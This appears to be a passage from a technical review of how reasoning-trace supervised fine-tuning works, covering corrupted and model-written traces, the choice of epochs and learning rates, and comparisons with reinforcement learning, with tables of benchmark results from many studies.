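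Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences did not hurt performance, even on long problems. In a trace of up to 15 sentences, that affects only one or two quantities, which the model can probably work out without writing them down. The scrambled block can also contain useful information. In one output from the model trained with 30% scrambling, the first readable line correctly used 13 as the number of supermarkets on Wall Street. The scrambled text before it contained 22, 14 and 13, the values that the missing lines should have produced. A program counts that trace as invalid because it cannot parse the block, even though those values are in it.

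Heavier scrambling destroyed the model's ability to extrapolate. With half the sentences scrambled, the model still beat answer-only training on 15-operation problems, but not on 20-operation problems. The zero scores after 75% scrambling exaggerate the loss of reasoning, because those models mostly kept writing without reaching an answer.

### Disordered and wrong steps

In Knights and Knaves, order matters because each contradiction depends on the roles assumed before it. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT4o-mini on traces with shuffled steps, and separately on traces with one step replaced by a step from another puzzle, with the names adjusted to fit. Accuracy on new puzzles still rose during training in both cases. One wrong step slowed learning and lowered accuracy compared with correct traces, and shuffling the steps did more harm.

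The remaining gain may have come from the answers, which were still correct. The same model improved a great deal when trained on answers alone, so its improvement with shuffled steps is not evidence that it learned anything from them. It improved more with correct steps than with shuffled ones, which is evidence that it learned from the content of the correct steps.

Xie and colleagues also found that Llama3-8B improved after answer-only training in which every answer was wrong. They had flipped a random number of roles in each solution, and they suggest that the model learned from the roles that were still right. That explanation is weaker if every number from one to five was equally likely, because an average of three roles in a five-person puzzle would then be wrong, and the most common single answer would be the solution with every role reversed. The model may have learned how the islanders'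 roles depend on one another, or just how to give a usable answer. The test prompt included a worked example, which could have shown it which way round the roles should go.

Errors lower accuracy much more when they carry through to the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used a program to corrupt human-written solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The program changed one equation in a solution, for example by multiplying instead of dividing, and recalculated the later lines. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, on 360 corrupted versions of the training set and one clean version. With two attempts per problem, accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean data to an average of 13.8% when every example was corrupted.

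Some versions of the experiment corrupted only the trace or only the answer. Wrong traces with correct answers did the least harm, and correct traces with wrong answers did the most. The second result is unsurprising, because a model that imitated such examples perfectly would score zero even though its reasoning was correct up to the last line. Errors in the first equation did more harm than errors in the last, presumably because they make more of the later lines wrong.

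Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested the effect of wrong reasoning steps in question answering. A rule-based program wrote traces with two parts, the type of question and the relevant fact from the accompanying text. One question asked where a man was employed while he worked at Haigazian University. The correct trace gave the relation between the two jobs as "during" and copied the sentence about his job at the History Museum of Armenia. The wrong trace gave a different relation and an irrelevant fact, but the answer after it was still correct.

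The experiments used three datasets. CoTemp has questions about events that overlap in time, MARCO has real search queries with web passages, and bAbI has short stories that test simple reasoning.

| Dataset and model | Answers alone | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
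| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces do not necessarily improve answers, and their results support this. But the experiment is a poor test of whether models learn from the content of traces, because training on correct traces clearly beat training on answers alone in only one of the seven rows. In that row, the answer-only model scored so low that it may have failed to answer in the expected form. Most of the questions require finding one or a few facts, which the models could evidently do without writing anything first.

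Oddly, in the MARCO results, models trained on wrong facts picked the right fact more often than models trained on right ones (53% versus 41% for Qwen, 44% versus 21% for Llama). Either the corruption or the scoring of that step may not have worked as intended.

The same study compares rule-generated traces with model-written ones, which few studies do. On CoTemp, traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave the highest accuracy for every model tested except Qwen3-8B, while the correct rule-generated traces generally gave the lowest. Human readers rated the rule-generated traces the easiest to understand and the R1 traces the hardest. The R1 traces were much more verbose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the traces were produced.

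### Model-written traces with wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested whether models could still learn from model-written traces with wrong answers, which developers usually discard. They had Gemma-2-27B solve the training problems of several benchmarks, separated its traces by whether the answer was right, and fine-tuned smaller models on each set. They also had Gemma-2-27B write deliberately flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with traces that reached the right answer. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B on competition mathematics.

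| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | 17% |
| Model-written, right answers | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19% |
| 25% deliberately flawed | 18% |
| 50% deliberately flawed | 14% |
| 75% deliberately flawed | 12% |
| All deliberately flawed | 8% |

Training on traces with wrong answers worked slightly better than training on human-written solutions, but a wrong answer is a weak form of corruption. Chandra and colleagues examined ten such traces from Gemma and found only minor problems in six. They also found fundamental flaws in four of ten traces with right answers. Fine-tuning on thoroughly flawed reasoning lowered accuracy to below the 12% that the model scored before fine-tuning when given no examples.

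Training on traces with wrong answers hurt performance more on Countdown, perhaps because a solution needs an exact sequence of operations. Three small models scored 34–38% after training on traces with right answers and 16–21% after training on traces with wrong answers. On GSM8K, models did as well with wrong-answer traces as with right-answer traces, though each training set had only 594 examples.

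Style accounts for some of the advantage over human-written solutions. When Gemma-2-27B reworded the human solutions without changing their reasoning, accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter model. Chandra and colleagues argue that models learn more easily from text close to what they would write. Each reported accuracy is the highest that the run reached on the test set, so small differences deserve little weight.

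*Hint Tuning* (2026) also argues that model-written traces with wrong answers are useful. It compared a full set of 1,000 traces with the 421 that had correct answers, so the benefit could come from having more than twice as many examples. Keeping only correct answers also removed many of the longest traces.

In 2024, Havrilla and Iyer studied noise in algorithmic traces. Chandra and colleagues report that the pair found models tolerate many isolated mistakes but are very sensitive to errors that corrupt all the later steps. This fits the school mathematics results, where an error in the first equation did more harm than one in the last.

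### Why mazes and arithmetic disagree

Small models trained on swapped traces solved most of the mazes they trained on but failed on long iGSM arithmetic problems. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar mazes had a new structure but the same 30-by-30 grid, while harder iGSM problems require more operations in sequence, where written steps matter most.

The iGSM results for each number of operations support this.

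| Training traces | 4 operations | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answers alone) | 100% | 96.9% | 84.6% | 58.2% | 40.9% | 24.7% |
| Swapped | 100% | 89.2% | 66.4% | 36.6% | 33.9% | 19.9% |
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |

The model trained on swapped traces did well on problems short enough to solve without intermediate steps, but failed on longer ones. It failed even within the training range, so extrapolation alone does not explain the failure. Only correct traces kept accuracy high, and neither their layout nor their length can explain this.

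Qwen3-8B solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes after answer-only training, so mazes can also be solved without written steps. A maze's answer is a list of cells, so even an answer-only model writes its solution one move at a time, whereas an iGSM answer is a single number. But Qwen is much larger than the small maze models and had extensive pretraining, so its success doesn't explain why the small models did so much better when trained on swapped logs than on answers alone.

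Extra computation is one possible reason, since even meaningless tokens give a transformer more passes through its layers. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which repeated filler tokens worked almost as well as written steps on a task whose parts a model can do in parallel. The iGSM data rule out such a benefit from swapped traces on that task, since the model did worse with them than with no trace. Qwen's maze results also count against this explanation. It remains possible for the small maze models, because a model might process many corridors in parallel. Replacing every token in the logs with a dot would test this.

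The answer-only maze model may also have been undertrained. It trained for the same number of steps as the others, about four passes through the 500,000 mazes, but each example had far fewer tokens to learn from without the logs. The iGSM models, by contrast, trained on about 51 million freshly generated problems. Lehnert and colleagues had found that search logs helped most when maze data were scarce. If the small model needed more training to learn how the grid's coordinates relate to each other, swapped logs could provide it. Qwen would gain nothing from that training if it had already learned this. This explanation fits both sets of maze results, but nobody has tested it by training the small answer-only model for longer.

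Swapped logs probably beat correct ones in some mazes because correct logs are harder to fit. A model trained on correct logs has to match thousands of tokens to the particular maze and may break down on an unfamiliar one before it reaches the path, whereas a model trained on swapped logs can write a familiar log for any maze. Across the five test sets, the first log error was a malformed line in 31.1% of outputs from the random-wall model trained on correct logs, and in 4.5% from the one trained on swapped logs. This 27-point gap is larger than the 17-point gap in average accuracy, so malformed lines could explain the whole accuracy difference, although the researchers did not report how many malformed logs led to a wrong path. On loop-free mazes, where Qwen reproduced the correct logs almost perfectly, swapped logs had no advantage.

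## Experiments that vary data size, epochs and learning rate

A model that fails a test may not have trained for long enough, as perhaps happened to the small maze model that learned from answers alone. The amount of training depends on the learning rate and on the number of steps, which is

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}.$$

Very different schedules can have the same number of steps. For example, 20,480 × 8 ÷ 256, 2,560 × 8 ÷ 32 and 20,480 × 1 ÷ 32 all give 640 steps.

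Ren and colleagues compared these three schedules. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-14B on long mathematics traces generated by Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with correct answers. Most of the evidence on training schedules comes from experiments with model-written traces like these.

| Examples | Epochs | Batch size | Examples processed | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
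|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 8 | 256 | 163,840 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |
| 2,560 | 8 | 32 | 20,480 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| 20,480 | 1 | 32 | 20,480 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% |

The two runs with a batch size of 32 are the cleanest comparison because they processed the same number of examples in the same number of steps. Training on 2,560 problems eight times worked much better than training on 20,480 problems once, even in science and programming, which were not in the training set. The run with a batch size of 256 scored higher still, which Ren and colleagues attribute to its more varied data. But that run also processed eight times as many examples, so the benefit may have come from the extra computation.

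### The dip and the recovery

Earlier studies had found that SFT on mathematics does little to improve performance in other subjects. Ren and colleagues got a similar result after one epoch (80 steps), but a different one after eight. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Step | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | IFEval (following instructions) | Tokens per MATH500 answer |
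|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 61.8% | 64.2% | 1,100 |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 40.8% | 35.6% | 22,700 |
| 40 | 88.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 69.5% | 45.4% | 7,300 |
| 80 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 71.5% | 58.2% | 6,700 |
| 320 | 94.9% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 5,400 |
| 640 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 74.2% | 68.4% | 5,300 |

The drop came by step 20, when the model had trained on only about 5,000 examples. The learning rate, which rises to its peak over the first 64 steps, was still below a third of that peak.

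Part of the drop probably came from unfinished answers. At step 20, answers on MMLU-Pro averaged 27,300 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many must have been cut off before reaching a conclusion. The model had learned to write at length before it learned to make progress towards an answer. In wrong answers to GPQA questions, the frequency of phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck" rose from about one per 1,000 tokens before training to 26 at step 40, then fell to 10 by the end.

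One geometry problem shows the change. At step 40, the model derived an equation it could not solve, noted several times that it was stuck, and ran out of space. At step 640, it made an arithmetic mistake, noticed that a second method gave a different result, and then found and corrected the mistake.

Ren and colleagues therefore suggest using response length as a rough sign of the stage a model has reached. Very long responses with low scores suggest that the model needs more training. The sign is only rough because small models keep writing long responses after extended training.

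The dip and recovery also appeared with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and with programming traces from QwQ-32B. On MATH500, the base model Granite-4.1-8B fell from 74.5% to 20.1%, then rose to 92.9%. But recovery is not guaranteed, and there was little or none when the training data were short human-written solutions of mixed quality. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 58.9% to 42.9% on MATH500 and ended at 56.2%, although it gained 12 points on MMLU-Pro.

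The researchers doubled training to 16 epochs to see when it becomes excessive. Scores held steady or kept rising when the learning rate decayed from its usual peak of 5 × 10⁻⁵. With a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, some scores outside mathematics fell late in training. With a constant rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, scores fell broadly, even in mathematics, and answers grew longer again. In this setup, overtraining did serious damage only when a high rate, no decay and many epochs were combined.

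Longer training did not reverse the decline in safety. Ren and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on 300 harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The model fully complied with 20.0% of them before fine-tuning, 53.7% after eight epochs on the long traces and 23.3% after training without the exploratory reasoning. A developer who trains until the reasoning scores recover therefore still has to check safety separately.

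### Repetition against fresh examples

The advantage of repetition appears in more than one model. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three base models on model-written traces covering mathematics, programming and general conversation. They used a batch size of one, so the number of steps was the number of examples times the number of epochs. Every run in the table took 51,200 steps. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, and the last column gives the share of training tokens that Olmo3-7B predicted correctly.

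| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

Gains stopped once a model had nearly memorized its training traces, and further repetition hurt both Qwen models. The researchers suggest using near-memorization as the criterion for stopping training. They chose each model's learning rate using single-epoch runs, which should have favoured training for one epoch, so a poor choice of rate is unlikely to explain the advantage of repetition.

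Repeating the data seems to have improved accuracy on GPQA mainly by teaching Olmo3-7B to finish its answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens. The model completed only 31% of its answers after one epoch, compared with 99% after 16. Among completed answers, accuracy was 43.0% after one epoch and 40.6% after 16. The questions that the one-epoch model finished were probably easier, so this comparison may hide some improvement in reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for AIME.

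They think repetition may bring out abilities the base model already has. Another of their results fits that view, as Olmo3-7B learned about as much from traces with wrong answers as from traces with right ones. After 16 epochs on 400 examples, it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 when trained on traces with wrong answers and 37.3% when trained on traces with right ones.

Repeating examples is a better use of a fixed number of training steps than adding new ones, but more good traces still helped when the number of epochs stayed the same. With 16 epochs on traces written by Qwen3-8B, the average score rose from 26.1% with 400 examples to 35.5% with 1,600. With traces from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, it stayed at about 21%.

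Training repeatedly on a small set of traces may also leave a model fragile. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compares a model trained this way on traces for 575 problems with one trained on traces for 4,441, all written by gpt-oss-120b. Straight after this training, the two scored about the same on AIME, 73.7% and 72.9%. The difference appeared only after a later round of instruction tuning, when the first model fell to 11.0% and the second rose to 78.0%. The first model's answers had become very short, and about 40% of them lacked a final answer in the required box.

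### Small sets of traces that do harm

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, found that fine-tuning on a small set of traces can make a model worse. They fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models on 8,000 to 220,000 mathematics traces generated by DeepSeek-R1. Qwen2.5-14B's average score on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 50% to 45% with 8,000 traces but rose to 66% with 32,000. Gemma-3-1B started at 24%, lost about three quarters of that score with 8,000 traces, and recovered only to 15% with 220,000.

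The models picked up the style of the traces first. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen answers that reconsidered earlier steps rose from under 5% to about 75%, and such answers were much longer. To test whether length was the problem, Luo and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations, which require hardly any planning. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on them fell by 30% after this training, while its answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens. With more training data, answers became shorter and more accurate. Luo and colleagues conclude that models copy surface patterns before they learn the underlying reasoning, and that longer answers give errors more chances to accumulate.

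This looks like the dip that Ren and colleagues found, but too few steps cannot explain it here. Luo and colleagues used four epochs in batches of 8 for the smallest set and two epochs in batches of 128 for the largest, so every run took between 3,000 and 4,000 steps. The number of examples processed, however, grew from 32,000 to 440,000.

Some of the harm may have come from a mismatch between learning rate and batch size rather than from the shortage of traces. Every run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but small batches make each update noisier, so a rate that suits batches of 128 may be too high for batches of 8.

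Small training sets can also help. Ren and colleagues got large gains from 2,560 traces, and Kopiczko and colleagues got them from 400. Both teams started from base models, whereas Luo and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to give short, orderly answers and could lose that ability during fine-tuning.

### The case for small learning rates

Some researchers recommend shorter, less intensive training. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jiacheng Lin and colleagues (not the team behind the Sokoban tests with renamed moves), which found that smaller learning rates give a better balance between performance on the trained task and other abilities.

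A reasoning model fine-tuned on a new subject may stop producing valid reasoning traces even if its answers remain good. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) tested for this collapse at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, with one run at each. For one 8-billion-parameter model trained on chemistry, lower rates delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on iGSM, the synthetic word problems. Ordinary SFT gave the highest scores on trained tasks and the greatest losses on other tasks. Another method in the comparison, Low-SFT, raised iGSM accuracy from 14–23% to 93–97% across three model sizes but lowered general scores by about 8 points.

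These results conflict less with the case for longer training than they seem to, because keeping old abilities and gaining new ones are different goals. A learning rate of zero would preserve every old ability but teach nothing. Small rates will therefore tend to look better in studies that mainly measure what a model has kept, especially if it was instruction-tuned and had many abilities to lose, while more training will look better in studies that start from a base model and measure what it has gained.

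A low learning rate can also leave a model partway through the dip when training ends. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B at 1 × 10⁻⁵ for two epochs, or 160 steps. Its final scores were almost the same as those at step 40 of the main run, which had a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

| Point in training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
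| Peak rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, step 40 | 88.1% | 39.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 69.5% | 45.4% |
| Peak rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, step 160 | 88.9% | 39.0% | 38.2% | 40.1% | 69.4% | 41.6% |

The learning rates summed over all steps are similar, about 0.0006 for the main run at step 40 and 0.0008 for the slower run, if the slower run also used warm-up and decay. The lower rate seems to have changed the model in much the same way, but more slowly. It did not protect old abilities over a short run. After one epoch, the instruction-following score had fallen from 64.2% to 40.5% at the lower rate and to 54.3% at the higher one.

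Longer training does not always help. In a 2025 study by Jin and colleagues, scores on changed problems first rose and then fell, the reverse of a dip and recovery. Yu and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that the choice of tasks may explain the difference. The scores of the Sokoban models trained with a fixed prompt also rose and then fell, because every further step rewarded the models for ignoring the instructions. More epochs can help a model learn a long and varied trace, but they cannot teach it to use information that never mattered in training.

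Developers who tune settings for model-written traces tend to choose many epochs and moderate learning rates. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) used a grid search for each of five models. The selected settings were 8 to 10 epochs for all five, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for four of them and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest.

### Long training on rule-generated traces

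In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed record of how models learn from program-written traces over time. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities, such as people's heights. One task was to name the tallest of several people and another was to sort them by height. The trace listed the relevant heights before the answer. The training data included every individual fact, but its comparison and sorting questions used only 90% of the entities. The test questions used the other 10%.

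The model's accuracy at sorting three new entities was 92% with traces and 18% without them. Traces did not help when a question asked for the one entity that met several conditions. The model usually listed the candidates for each condition correctly but almost never found the one that appeared in every list.

In comparison and sorting tasks, the model began to give correct answers before it produced fully correct traces. Pengmei and colleagues measured how often the answer was correct and how often both the answer and the whole trace were correct. The gap between these two rates was near zero at first, widened in the middle of training and then closed. It was larger for harder problems. They conclude that the model finds a shortcut to the answer before it learns to follow the procedure.

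The gap alone does not prove that the model used a shortcut. The model learned individual steps faster than answers, but a whole trace is correct only if every step is. If each of three heights is right 80% of the time, independently, all three are right only 51% of the time. A wrong height also leaves the answer correct if the same person is still the tallest. In either case, an audit halfway through training would make the model's reasoning look worse than it later became. Longer training does not always help, however. When Puduppully and colleagues doubled it, results hardly changed on iGSM problems longer than those in training.

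Pengmei and colleagues also fitted accuracy on the test questions to a curve:

$$\text{accuracy}(t) = \frac{L}{1 + \exp\left[-k\,(\log_{10} t - \log_{10} t_0)\right]}.$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, $L$ is the highest accuracy the curve approaches, $t_0$ is the step at which it reaches half of $L$, and $k$ sets how steeply it rises. For sorting three entities with the smallest training set, the fitted values are $L$ = 0.887, $k$ = 5.67 and $t_0$ = 86,000. The fitted accuracy is 18% after 50,000 steps and 79% after 200,000. A researcher who stopped at 50,000 steps might conclude that the model could not learn to sort new entities.

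This rise came earlier when the data was more varied. When the number of training questions per fact increased from 3.6 to 12.6, $t_0$ fell from 86,000 steps to 55,000. The batch size was the same, so at any step the model with more questions had repeated each one fewer times. New examples therefore helped more than repetition, the opposite of what Kopiczko and colleagues found. A likely reason is that their models were pretrained and may have needed only to learn how to use long reasoning and bring it to a conclusion, while a model trained from scratch has to discover the rule itself. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on solver traces could resemble either case, and the three schedules that Ren and colleagues used would be a good way to test which.

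The table compares what other work on rule-generated traces found about data size and length of training.

| Study and task | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, Knights and Knaves | 1,000 or 10,000 traces | Accuracy on puzzles of the trained size rose from 31% to 84% |
| Xie and colleagues, Knights and Knaves | Three to five epochs on 10,000 traces | Accuracy on two-person puzzles fell from 26% to 12% |
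| Gai and colleagues, brackets and Sokoban | 1,000–20,000 logs, 3,000–8,000 iterations | Little change |
| Lehnert and colleagues, mazes | Number of training mazes | Logs had the greatest advantage over answers alone when mazes were few |
| Yao and colleagues, two-hop questions | Training steps | Almost perfect on new questions about familiar facts after about 4,000 steps |
| Pengmei and colleagues, sorting | 3.6 to 12.6 questions per fact | Earlier rise in accuracy |

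Some of these comparisons change two things at once. Xie and colleagues trained for five epochs in both of the runs they compared, so the larger dataset also meant ten times as many steps if the batch size was the same. More importantly, every row measures performance on the kind of problem the model was trained on, so none shows how the amount of training affects transfer to a new family of problems.

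There is even less evidence on learning rates. None of the results in the table comes from varying the rate. Alberghi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on one task, finding shortest paths, and compared a fixed rate with one that fell steadily from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to zero. The falling rate gave a better peak result but made results vary more. No published study seems to have fine-tuned a pretrained model on solver traces at a range of learning rates and then tested it on new families.

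The omission matters because optimization can determine whether any transfer appears, as it did when Morishita and colleagues changed the optimizer in their training on logic proofs.

### What a null result has to report

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a failure under a single training schedule. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sort a list of numbers by swapping them, using 5,000 shortest solutions that a breadth-first search program generated. They trained for up to three epochs in batches of 8, or at most 1,875 steps, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Gains shrank as problems required deeper search and were negligible beyond a depth of 40, which the researchers consider consistent with a limit of the model's architecture.

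Too little training could also explain the result. A small error rate at each step would also make the gains shrink with depth, and further training might have lowered it. The researchers used early stopping, which ends a run when the loss on held-out examples stops improving. In the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, that loss rose while accuracy on reasoning tests was still improving, so early stopping can end training too soon.

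Researchers can blame the traces for a failure to transfer only if they report the number of examples, epochs, batch size and learning rate, and try at least one higher and one lower learning rate. They also need to test the model at several points in training, until performance on the new problems levels off. For Qwen3-14B, a single test on GPQA-Diamond would have shown a loss of 12 points at step 20 but a gain of 22 points at step 640.

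Training loss cannot replace benchmark scores. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared fine-tuning on traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. The R1 traces led to much lower training loss but worse results on reasoning benchmarks. Removing the R1 traces that branched most often into new approaches improved results by up to 5.1% on AIME 2025.

The study should also show that the model learned the family it was trained on, since otherwise there is little to transfer. It should report the share of answers that reach a conclusion and the accuracy among those, so that readers can tell bad reasoning from reasoning that never finishes. A larger model would help rule out a lack of capacity, and repeated runs would help rule out chance.

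Kabra and colleagues report the most direct negative result for rule-generated traces, but their experiments meet only some of these conditions. Both of their models learned the arithmetic they were trained on, but they were very small and the SFT settings were mostly defaults. The result is therefore good evidence against transfer in small models under one schedule, and much weaker evidence about what larger models could learn from the same traces.

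## Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Kabra and colleagues found that models trained with RL on arithmetic problems transferred better to Wikipedia questions than models trained with SFT on worked solutions to the same problems. Results like this support the view that RL teaches general reasoning and SFT does not, but the methods differ in more than their objective. SFT trains the model to imitate every trace it is given as if it were correct, whereas in RL the model also learns from its failures and produces new attempts as it improves.

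A common RL method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1. The model makes a group of attempts at each question, and a checker gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$. GRPO compares that reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if $A_i$ is negative, but limits how much one update can change the model. If 4 of 16 attempts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, $A_i$ is about 1.7 for the correct attempts and −0.6 for the wrong ones.

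If every attempt fails, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens often. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts on more than half of the problems in a widely used mathematics set.

### Where "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. One task was General Points, the make-24 card game that Lin and colleagues later reused. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was V-IRL, in which a model follows directions through real streets. The directions were compass directions in training and relative ones, such as "slightly left", in the test. The prompt always stated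 the current rule.

After a first round of SFT, training continued with either more SFT or RL, with the same amount of compute for each. The RL method was PPO, the earlier algorithm on which GRPO is based. The table shows the results under the changed rules.

| Task | After the first SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Points, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| General Points, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
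| V-IRL, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The V-IRL figures are for single steps. With images, models trained with either method completed no more than 1% of whole routes. The pattern was similar when the appearance of the cards changed instead of the rules. RL on black suits raised the model's success rate on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while more SFT on black suits lowered it to 13.7%.

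SFT clearly did harm here, but the two methods had very different data. The SFT targets for the card game listed the cards, their values and a correct formula, but didn't show the search for that formula. The RL model could try each hand up to five times, with a message from a checker after each failure, and the test counted a hand as solved if any attempt succeeded. RL's gain under the changed rule depended heavily on these retries, at only 0.5 percentage points with one round of checking and 6.0 points with ten.

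Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples whose prompts included failed attempts and the checker's messages. The model still got worse under the changed rule, and they concluded that SFT itself was at fault. But the prompts still stated the same rule every time. Lin and colleagues corrected this flaw by varying the prompts. When they also included reasoning traces, SFT matched or beat their RL baseline, although an RL-trained model had written those traces.

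### Giving SFT as much data as RL

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gap would close if SFT had similar data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve others in areas such as science and planning. GRPO raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on the mathematics benchmarks and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the others.

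The SFT traces came from either Qwen3-14B or the RL-trained model. With one correct trace per problem, SFT did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse elsewhere. Traces from the RL-trained model transferred better than those from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture with 70% from the RL-trained model did better than either alone.

RL had used eight attempts per problem, however, so the researchers changed the SFT dataset to match RL in other ways.

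| What they matched to RL | Training traces | SFT results outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | About 15,000 | Well below RL |
| Problems that RL solved at least once | About 10,000 | Better, but still below RL |
| Correct attempts | About 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| All attempts, including wrong ones | About 138,000 | About equal to RL |

SFT did better than RL when the SFT data contained 138,000 traces, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. A separate control for compute supported the finding that more data helped.

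Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit to rare solution methods. They used Qwen3-32B to label the methods in the traces and found 138, most of them uncommon. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used rare methods more often in tests and solved more questions with them. This fits the explanation but does not show that the rare methods caused the improvement.

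They also proved a theorem about a one-layer model. Each question has $K$ correct answers, and each answer follows from a different clue in the question. The SFT data mostly use one of these answers, while RL rewards them all. Both methods learn to answer ordinary questions, so the theorem compares them on questions that contain only one clue. For RL, the error is at most proportional to $1/K^3$, whichever clue is left. SFT has the same guarantee only for answers that make up at least $1/\log K$ of its training data. For answers that make up at most $1/K$, SFT is right with probability at most one half.

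The theorem gives a clear reason why varied traces might help. But shares of the data cannot add up to more than one, so at most $\log K$ of the $K$ answers can reach the higher threshold. The theorem therefore does not prove that enough data would make SFT equal to RL on every method. It also favours RL by assuming that RL can calculate its expected reward exactly, whereas a real model has to find a correct answer by trial and error.

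Some of the gap in the experiments probably came from answer format. Questions in MMLU-Pro usually have ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The base model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7%, and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's traces only 1.1%. The last model must mostly have failed to give usable answers. MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard together account for nearly 6 of the 10 points that RL gained outside mathematics.

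The best SFT data also depended on RL, because the RL-trained model generated most of the traces. The study therefore shows that SFT can transfer what a model learned through RL, but not that SFT alone could have produced the same learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which covers models that process images, also focuses on the data and tries to close the generalization gap by filtering SFT examples.

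### Solver traces as preparation for RL

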